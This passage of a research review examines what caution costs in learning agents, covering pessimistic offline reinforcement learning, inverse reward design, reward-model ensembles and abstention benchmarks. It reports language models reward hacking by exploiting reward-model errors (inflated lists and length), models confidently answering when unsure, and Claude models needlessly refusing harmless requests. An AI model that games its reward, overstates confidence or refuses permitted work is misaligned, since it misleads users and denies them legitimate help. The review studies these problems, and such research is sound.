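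| Implicit Q-learning | 69% | 56% |

The negated reward is positive at almost every step here, so failed attempts, which run for 500 steps, earn more than quick successes. Yet training on this reward lowered the success rates of ATAC and PSPI by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Imitation, which uses no reward, succeeded 71 per cent of the time, so ATAC gained almost nothing on average from the right reward.

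The positive bias in these datasets also comes from how the experimenters ended episodes. They ended each successful episode with a marker that the algorithm interprets to mean the agent can stay at the goal forever, and let failed episodes run to the time limit. In the original benchmark, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally have no positive bias.

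The decision transformer was also insensitive to the reward on many tasks, possibly because it doesn't explicitly maximise return. On hopper-medium, for example, it scored between 62 and 64 with all four rewards. Insensitivity alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent is pessimistic.

### Estimating positive data bias

Li and colleagues propose to estimate a dataset's bias by training an agent on each of the three wrong rewards and measuring its true return:

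$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{rand}},\, J_{\text{neg}}),\; 0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of the agents trained on the wrong rewards. If we take a normalised score of 100 as the best return, ATAC's scores give $100/8.5$, or about 12, for hopper-medium and $100/58.6$, or 1.7, for halfcheetah-medium. The value would be 1 if an agent scored zero with one of the wrong rewards, and infinite if it matched the best return with all three.

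A low estimate does not necessarily mean the true reward would help. On halfcheetah-random, the estimate is 1.02 because ATAC scored 2.2 with every wrong reward, but it also scored 2.2 with the true one. The formula compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the estimate reflects both the reward and the quality of the data. Comparing the agent with one trained on the same data with the true reward would separate these effects. The estimate also varies with the algorithm and requires trials in the true environment.

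Researchers can use the same three wrong rewards as a control when comparing algorithms. If an agent does as well with zero rewards as with true ones, its score is weak evidence that it can maximise return. This matters most for preference learning, where an agent learns the reward from people's judgements about which of two recordings is better. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most offline work of this kind had used D4RL, where a useless learned reward can still produce a good policy. They built new datasets on which the reward matters, and found that existing methods failed to learn many tasks even with a large number of human judgements. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses one of these datasets.

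In *TROFI*, by contrast, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) stress the importance of the reward. Their agents learned a reward from human preferences and did about as well on D4RL as agents with the true reward. They found that a well-designed reward was essential for value estimates to match the agent's actual returns. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because an agent can choose well even when its value estimates are wrong.

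Two teams have found the basic effect independently. Li and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that Shin, Dragan and Brown had already trained good policies on D4RL with zero and random rewards, using other algorithms. They did not test agents that learn a model of the world or learn from images, so it is less clear how far the effect extends to those.

### Removing unsafe data

If pessimism keeps an agent within its data, a developer might be able to make the agent safe by deleting the unsafe behaviour from the data. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks in which a simulated point or car incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, using the true reward and changing nothing else.

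ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised method for each task, which was given the full data and the limit, stayed within it on 7. On average, ATAC earned about 16 per cent less reward than those methods. These results come from only three training runs per setting, and Li and colleagues call them preliminary.

On the four tasks where the agent has to move in a circle, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit, even though its data contained no unsafe steps. The safety guarantee requires that some safe policy can stay within the remaining data indefinitely. Deleting the unsafe steps may leave only recordings that break off just before the danger, with no examples of how to avoid it. Li and colleagues suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets, since the specialised methods also had trouble with most of them.

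### What a right reward can still add

An agent can be so pessimistic that it never leaves its data. If the policies available to it have true returns between 40 and 50, its true return will stay in that range whatever reward it is trained on. This 10-point range limits both the harm from a wrong reward and the benefit from a right one. Both ends of the range are higher when the data come from an expert than when the data are poor.

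On the halfcheetah-random dataset, ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, which means that it hardly moved forward. CQL, which is less tightly bound to its data, did much better than ATAC with the true reward (30.7) and slightly worse with the negated one (−5.4).

More diverse data makes an agent's score more sensitive to the reward it is trained on. When ATAC learned from hopper-medium-replay instead of hopper-medium, its score rose from 84.8 to 101.5 when trained on the true reward but fell from 91.5 to 48.1 when trained on the negated reward. Diverse data is therefore useful to a developer who trusts the reward, but one who doubts it may be better off with a narrow set of good examples. On walker2d, diverse data also increased the agent's sensitivity to the reward but did not improve its best score.

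Li and colleagues suggest using this effect by choosing data that steer the agent towards good behaviour when the reward is imperfect. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses pessimism, in agents that infer a reward from demonstrations. Such an agent usually has to learn a new policy for each guess at the reward. Pessimism speeds this up by giving very low values to actions that never occur in the data, so the agent doesn't need to try them.

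The bias in the data can also favor bad behavior. Suppose a hospital's records end when a patient recovers and goes home, so the longest records belong to the patients who stay ill. An agent that treats the end of a record as a dead end would prefer treatments that keep patients in hospital. Even the correct reward, say 1 for each recovery, might not change this if the penalty for a dead end is large enough. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may likewise reproduce racial or gender bias in its data, and that correcting the rewards would not easily remove it. In the hospital example, the developer could mark each recovery as a permanent success, as the experimenters did for the robot arm, but would first have to notice that the records end because patients recover.

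## What does caution cost when the goal itself is uncertain?

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, pessimistic agents optimized a wrong reward as if it were correct, constrained only by the limits of their data. Other researchers have built agents that treat the reward itself as uncertain. These experiments are the closest to goal translation, though some measure only the harm that caution prevents, not the reward lost to it.

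### Why more data may not settle the goal

Suppose a designer steers a robot across many maps of dirt and grass, and the robot has to work out what she wants. Reward A gives 10 for reaching a target, −1 for every step and a further −2 for every step on grass. Reward B is the same except that it also gives −100 for stepping into lava. None of the maps contains lava, so the best route is always the same under A and B. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two rewards after the robot has seen the data are

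$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first ratio on the right is exactly 1 however many routes the designer demonstrates, so the demonstrations don't change the odds. The robot's uncertainty matters only when it meets lava. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this problem partial identifiability and works out which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged.

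The doubt can persist even if the agent has seen everything its goal refers to. Suppose pressing a lever lights a green or a red lamp with equal probability, and nothing else depends on the lamp. One reward function gives 1 for either colour, and another gives 2 for green and 0 for red. Pressing the lever is worth 1 on average under both, so both lead to the same choices even after thousands of presses. But if a new lever always lights the red lamp, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

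*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that some kinds of training data can't single out the true reward. There is always another reward that fits the data equally well but can take any value wherever actions have different effects in a new environment than they did in training.

A different kind of data can help identify the right reward. If a second lever lights the green lamp 80 per cent of the time, pressing it is worth 1 under one reward and 1.6 under the other, so a person who prefers it to a guaranteed 1.3 reveals which reward is right. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can also remove the ambiguity, according to results that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on. Those results assume near-perfect demonstrators. *Towards the Transferability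 of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which the two environments differ enough but the demonstrators are only approximately optimal, and an agent trained on the learned reward does very badly in a third environment.

An agent that waits for ordinary experience to settle such a doubt about its goal may therefore stay cautious forever. It gives up reward in every new situation where the possible goals require different actions, until someone supplies evidence that distinguishes between the goals.

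### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition of it. She wrote it with a particular training environment in mind, so it is weak evidence of how she values anything absent from that environment.

In their method, a reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of the terrain. The robot first works out which features it would collect, on average, by following the stated reward in the training environment. Call these amounts $\tilde\phi$. If the designer's true weights are $w$, the probability that she would have stated this reward is

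$$P(\text{stated reward} \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

The product $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is how much she would like the resulting behaviour, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same quantity over all the rewards she could have stated. The robot then multiplies by a prior probability for each $w$ to get a distribution over her true goals.

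If the training environment has no lava, the amount of lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward she could have stated. The weight on lava then drops out of the numerator and denominator, so reading the reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. Even if she wrote a weight of 0 for lava, the robot treats this as an oversight that no test would have exposed.

The robot then samples a set of possible weights $w_i$ and plans the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

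$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i \; w_i \cdot \phi(s)$$

This version takes the minimum separately at every step. A less pessimistic version scores the whole path under each $w_i$ and takes the lowest total. Suppose a path crosses one cell of terrain X and one of terrain Y, and that one plausible reward gives 10 for X and −10 for Y while another does the reverse. The path is worth 0 under both, but the step-by-step rule scores it at −20, a total that neither reward gives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found the step-by-step rule substantially more robust. They suspect that their sample of rewards rarely included one that penalised every dangerous terrain at once, so the extra pessimism made up for imprecise inference.

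"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed on lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot avoided the lava in the simplest version. With two sensors, it entered the lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally.

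Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured only the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, not how much reward it gave up. Their test would have missed most of that loss anyway, because its only new terrain was harmful. They acknowledge that a robot planning this way would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

In a rough calculation, a four-step detour around an unfamiliar cell loses 4 if reward A is right and saves 96 if reward B is right. If these are the only two possibilities, the detour is worthwhile on average when B has a probability above 4 per cent. Under a third possible reward, C, which gives 100 for the unfamiliar cell, the detour loses 104. A worst-case planner takes the detour however likely C is, as long as B remains in its sample.

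### A worst case needs a zero point

Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of each plausible reward, which has no effect on an ordinary agent. Suppose going is worth 5 and staying 1 under one reward, while going is worth 3 and staying 4 under another. The worst case is 3 for going and 1 for staying, so the agent goes. If we subtract 1 from every value in the first reward and 4 from every value in the second, staying is worth 0 under both. The better action under each reward is unchanged, but the worst case is now −1 for going and 0 for staying, so the agent stays.

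Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. If the initial state is assigned zero reward under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. Using the robot's average behaviour in training as the reference point worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. Two agents with the same uncertainty about the reward and the same worst-case rule can therefore give up very different amounts of reward if their reference points differ.

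### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Inverse reward design only works if the robot's list of possible goals includes something close to the true one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, avoid this requirement with a method called attainable utility preservation. Their agent pursues its stated reward $R$ but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

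$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is the return the agent could get by pursuing auxiliary goal $i$ from then on. The auxiliary goals need not include the true one. The idea is that an action, such as breaking equipment, that ruins the agent's prospects for an arbitrary goal often ruins them for the true goal too. Like conservative goal translation, this approach keeps to the status quo.

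The penalty is small for actions the agent can easily undo. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.97 that Turner and colleagues used, the best attainable returns from two situations differ by at most 4.7 if the agent can get from either to the other in five steps. If it can't go back, the difference can reach 33. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, so the agent loses reward for picking up a useful tool.

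The method was tested in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells spread and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The stated reward ignored green cells, and the agent was never told that they mattered, but the side-effect score measured how far it disturbed them. The agent's single auxiliary goal was the output of a small network trained to compress images of the game into one number.

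The table compares it with PPO, which had the same stated reward and no penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Caution lowered reward on only one task, and Turner and colleagues show the size of that loss only in a graph. The gains on two tasks mean that PPO had not found the best policy, as in some of the constrained experiments. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction. The results show that an agent can avoid many side effects without earning less reward than an ordinary learner, but they don't measure how much reward a perfect learner would give up.

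The estimates also vary a lot. In a separate test on the first task, the agent with the default settings earned 98 per cent of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects, compared with 28 per cent in the table. The game generates its levels at random, and the agent's performance seems to depend on which levels it gets.

A heavier penalty can leave the agent with no reward. The default final value of $\lambda$ was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. Like the constrained Doom agents that learned to stand still, it probably learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing before it could learn a harmless way to do its task.

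The result also depends on what the agent tries to preserve. Another agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. It had fewer side effects than Turner and colleagues' agent on two tasks but consistently earned less reward. On the task where yellow cells appear by themselves, it usually earned no reward.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar doubt about the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If it finds answers that the reward model overrates, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

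Human comparisons leave the reward underdetermined in practice as well as in theory. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same human judgements about summaries. At the largest size used in this experiment, the models predicted held-out judgements with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 64 summaries only 26 per cent of the time.

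*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. Suppose five models score answer X at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five score answer Y at 1.

| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1 | X |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1 | Y |
| Average minus half the variance | 0 | 1 | Y |

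Choosing Y loses 2 if the four models that like X are right, and gains 3 if the fifth is right.

To measure such losses, Coste and colleagues needed a true reward to compare against, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They used it to label pairs of answers, and in some experiments they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised the answers of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the smaller models' scores. They then scored the results with the large model.

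In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a quarter of the labels wrong, the ensembles raised the final true score by about 75 per cent compared with a single reward model. Averaging still led to some overoptimisation, while the two pessimistic rules did not.

The next table shows how often the ensemble's answer had a higher true score than an answer obtained by selection or training with a single reward model. A quarter of the labels were again wrong.

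| Size of reward models and method | Average | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters, best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO training | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO training | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Pessimism improved the results in all four comparisons. It helped most when the language model was trained on the scores, which gave the model more opportunity to exploit errors than choosing among finished answers did. These net figures combine the bad answers that pessimism avoided with the good ones it passed over, so they don't show how large either group was.

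Pessimism about the reward also reduced the need for another form of caution, the KL penalty, which developers usually add to discourage departures from the original language model. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and this substantially lowered the true score. With either pessimistic rule, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and did not notably lower the true score.

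### When averaging does better

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human judgements instead of artificial labels and got less favourable results for pessimism. Before they could use the lowest score from their five reward models, they had to give the models a common zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so one model may score every answer 10 points lower than the other models do. Its score would then always be the lowest, and the other four would have no influence. To prevent this, they trained each model to keep the sum of its scores for the two answers in a pair close to zero.

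The table gives results for best-of-$n$ sampling with ensembles of five separately pretrained models. It shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original language model.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
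| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Helpful answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Helpful answers, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Helpful answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The lowest-score rule did 1.3 to 4.9 points better than a single model. In five of the six rows, it did 0.9 to 2.4 points worse than the average of the same five models. For helpful answers and the largest models, it lost about two thirds of the gain from averaging. The improvement over a single model therefore came from using five models, and pessimism usually reduced it.

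The exception was the smallest models on summaries, where both pessimistic rules did slightly better than averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that case. This would also help to explain why pessimism did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments, which put errors into a quarter of the labels.

When the language model trained on the scores for helpful answers, subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation lowered the average reward with the smallest models but barely changed it with the largest. With the same weak KL penalty throughout, averaging the scores of the smallest models led to a reward of 1.22, subtracting the standard deviation led to 0.64, and using a single model led to −0.35. With the largest models, the corresponding rewards were 2.55, 2.53 and 2.32.

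Neither study asked people to judge the final answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, but it was trained on the same human judgements as the ensembles, so it may share their mistakes. They therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those judgements. This second evaluation confirmed the advantage of ensembles but also revealed more reward hacking during training.

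### Errors that every model shares

Caution can give up reward without protecting against errors that all the plausible rewards share. In the data on helpful answers, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training with an ensemble, the language model wrote lists about half the time, because all five reward models scored them too highly. Summaries doubled in length for a similar reason. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers.

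No rule for combining the scores could have prevented this, because the lowest of five inflated scores is still inflated and a variance penalty has no effect when the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty about cases far from their training data, which are the cases optimisation pushes the language model towards.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

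Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three scoring rules are closely related. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores but pays a price $\beta$ for doing so. The resulting pessimistic score is

$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards $r$. If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can do almost nothing and the score equals the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest plausible reward. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

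The variance penalty can be too pessimistic for other distributions. The table shows the results of both formulas for answer X, which had scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2.

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Average minus variance/$2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |

At the lowest $\beta$, the variance penalty gives X a score of −6, even though no model scored it below −2. An agent using this rule could reject X in favour of an answer that all five models score at −5, which is over-pessimistic whichever model is right.

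Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as a default, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. The paper, which is purely theoretical, also derives a formula with the opposite sign. This formula raises the score of uncertain answers and is optimal under one Bayesian account if the agent has no concern for robustness. A developer cannot determine which sign to use from the mathematics alone.

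*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a small example in which caution sacrifices little reward. One action has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but its estimate is much more uncertain. If the estimates are 1.01 and 1.00 and both are unbiased, choosing the safer action gives up an expected reward of 0.01. The expected loss is larger when the uncertain action's estimated reward is much higher.

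Other recent methods mainly change how the agent measures its uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the language model's answers while still predicting people's preferences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features differ from those of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises answers that are unfamiliar to a separate network and applies this to best-of-$n$ sampling. Since these methods don't rely only on disagreement between reward models, they might catch some of the errors that the models in an ensemble share. Like other penalties on unfamiliar options, they may also reject unusually good answers.

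More caution can also make reward hacking worse, according to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which examines reasoning models that train on recorded data and then continue to learn online. Developers tend to assume that a model which stays closer to its starting point offline will be safer online. The paper reports that more conservative offline training made later reward hacking worse when the model exploited errors on unfamiliar inputs.

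### Changing the agent's own model of the world

None of these experiments gives an agent a goal defined in one model of the world and then replaces that model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the terrain, the work on transferable rewards changed the effects of actions, and in the language-model experiments the answers changed as training proceeded. De Blanc replaced the model in his corridor example but did not measure what caution would have lost.

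A harder version of Lavaland comes closest to a change of model. The designer thinks in terms of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot sees only 50 numbers for each cell, so she has to state her reward in terms the robot can use. In one variant, she fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to examples of the three familiar terrains. The cautious robot then avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions, even though it had no feature for lava.

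In another variant, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Both the literal and the cautious robot entered lava more often. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and no weighted sum of the 50 numbers could exactly reproduce a reward based on its labels. The cautious robot therefore had to approximate the goal with such a sum while working out how far to trust it.

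## Do the losses shrink as systems become more capable?

Most of the agents described so far are small, and a more capable system could lose either less or more through caution. It should be uncertain less often and judge more accurately when its uncertainty is justified, so it would pass over fewer good options. But it could also achieve more by acting, so it would lose more each time it did pass one over.

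### Abstention rate times the value of acting

A formula from Davidov and colleagues contains both effects. Let $\alpha$ be the share of cases on which a model abstains, $r_\perp$ the value of the fallback and $S$ the average reward on the cases it answers. The model's expected reward is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, r_\perp = S - \alpha\,(S - r_\perp)$$

The amount subtracted is the abstention rate times the advantage of acting over the fallback.

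Suppose a system abstains on 20 per cent of 1,000 tasks, and acting is worth 1 unit more than the fallback on each task. It loses 200 units. A more capable successor abstains on only 10 per cent, but acting is now worth 3 units more than the fallback, so it loses 300. The total loss rises by half even though the abstention rate halves. The successor would lose less than the original only if it abstained on fewer than 6.7 per cent of the tasks.

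The total loss can rise even as it falls as a share of what the system could achieve. Suppose each system faces 1,000 tasks, and the fallback is worth 1 per task, while acting is worth 2 for the original system and 4 for its successor. If the original uses the fallback on 200 tasks, it loses 200 out of a possible 2,000, or 10 per cent. If the successor uses it on 100 tasks, it loses 300 out of a possible 4,000, or 7.5 per cent.

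The example assumes that acting would go as well on the tasks the system abstains on as on the others. Those tasks are usually harder, so the real loss is smaller, and abstaining may be a net gain. Suppose acting would have been worth 3 more than the fallback on 60 of the successor's 100 abstentions, and 5 less on the other 40. Abstaining on all 100 then loses 180 and saves 200, a net gain of 20. If the successor could tell the two groups apart, it would abstain only on the 40 and gain the full 200.

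The fallback may improve too. If it is an earlier version of the same system, the developer can upgrade it with each release. In the example, if the fallback's value rose from 1 to 3, the advantage of acting would stay at 1 and the successor would lose only 100.

Greater capability also reduces some kinds of uncertainty more easily than others. A better model of the world can resolve uncertainty about facts, but in the earlier lava example, a more capable robot with the same demonstrations would be just as unsure about the reward.

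### Larger ensembles and memory

In offline reinforcement learning, Ni and colleagues varied the number of models in their unpenalised agent's ensemble and the agent's memory of the episode so far. Both help the agent deal with uncertainty. A larger ensemble represents more of the environments that fit the data.

The table shows average normalised scores. All the agents in the first three columns have memory.

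| Tasks | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | 100 models, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 65.9 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 59.8 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3) | 32.6 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4) | 28.8 | 33.2 | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Increasing the ensemble from 5 models to 100 raised the score in every group of tasks, by 5 to 14 points. The agent failed on AntMaze without memory and had moderate success with it, but memory slightly lowered the score on NeoRL. As in the penalty sweep, the differences between ensemble sizes may be somewhat overstated, because the smaller ensembles used settings tuned for 100 models. For the agent without memory, however, Ni and colleagues retuned the share of recorded experience.

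These are design changes tested on small simulated tasks, so they are weak evidence about general capability. They also don't measure how the loss from pessimism changes, since none of these agents had an uncertainty penalty. Measuring that would require repeating the penalty sweep at each ensemble size.

On D4RL locomotion, the unpenalised agent trailed the pessimistic method VIPO by 18 points with 5 models and by less than 4 with 100, so better handling of uncertainty removed most of pessimism's advantage over this agent. This evidence is indirect, but if the pattern holds more widely, the benefits of caution, like its costs, may shrink as agents become more capable. A penalty that helped a weak agent could then lower a stronger one's performance.

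### Do larger language models know when to abstain?

A language model may decline a request because it doesn't know the answer or because its developer has ruled out such requests. Greater capability could reduce the first kind of refusal, but the second depends on the developer's rules, so we need to look at them separately.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, including questions with false premises and questions about events after a model's training. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question from maths and science problems.

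Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. They also measured precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate. A model that abstains on 45 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones has a recall of 45 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. Precision was generally high in their tests, but recall was poor on most datasets. The models therefore erred mainly by abstaining too rarely, and they probably lost few right answers when they did abstain.

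Size made almost no difference to average recall across the versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, abstention was 24 per cent lower on average in the reasoning models. This is a fairly clean comparison because each pair shares the same architecture and original training.

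Letting one of these models reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy but not its recall, which stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training are responsible. They tested versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had published after each stage of training. Recall improved in most scenarios during the first two stages, which used example answers and human preferences, and then fell when the developers rewarded answers that a program could check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes a similar problem with tests that count only right answers, because a guess never scores lower than an abstention and may score higher.

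The models may also have had information they didn't use. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally represent whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain. A model that judges uncertainty better therefore doesn't necessarily make better decisions about when to act.

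The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same pattern in newer ones. It tested six models that interpret images and plan actions for robots, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. When the object named in the instruction was missing from the image, the models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, which is closer to a goal with several plausible translations, they abstained only 2.6 per cent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, size had little effect, and more reasoning effort reduced abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, cites earlier work in which failures to abstain persisted across model sizes and families.

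Newer models do seem better at abstaining when explicitly told to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 100 questions that all called for abstention because the models had no source to answer from. Without instructions, none of the models abstained on any question. With an instruction to abstain if they lacked evidence, the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions, and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100. However, the test can't detect needless abstention because it had no answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark does include answerable questions, and there a prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision.

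Frontier models still don't adjust their caution correctly when the prompt states what abstaining is worth. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a case study in which the prompt set the score at 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. By Chow's rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. Four frontier models abstained more often as $t$ rose, but when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9, they all scored less than if they had always abstained.

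For instance, when $t$ is 0.75, a model that abstains on 40 per cent of the questions and gets 60 per cent of the others right scores 0.66, but it would score 0.75 by abstaining on every question. At these settings, the models would have scored higher if they had abstained more. The paper also tested open models with a threshold applied to their recalibrated confidence. When $t$ was 0.5, this clearly did better than a prompt that allowed only an answer or an abstention, but the advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. The recalibration used the correct answers to the test questions, so a developer could expect a smaller benefit in practice.

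The abstention rate can therefore fall for two reasons. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, it fell because the successor was uncertain less often. It can also fall because training favours guessing. In that case too, the system gives up fewer good options, but it makes more errors on cases it should have left to the fallback.

Claude Opus 5 may show both. Its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes it as more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more prone to stating false facts. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

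A model can become more accurate and still make more errors if it abstains less. Suppose an older model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 150 wrong, while a newer one gets 680 right and 160 wrong. The newer model abstains on 160 questions instead of 250, and its selective risk falls from 20 to 19 per cent, although it makes 10 more errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. In some releases, errors have fallen. Anthropic reported a marked drop in false statements from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

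### Needless refusals under a developer's policy

Developers also test whether a model refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as a question about how a poison works. A refusal here is an error caused by caution, so these tests come closer than *AbstentionBench* to measuring a loss.

The rates at which models refuse harmless requests are low but have not fallen steadily. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, gives rates of 0.13 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5. Most of Opus 4.5's needless refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, and it refused more often when it reasoned at length.

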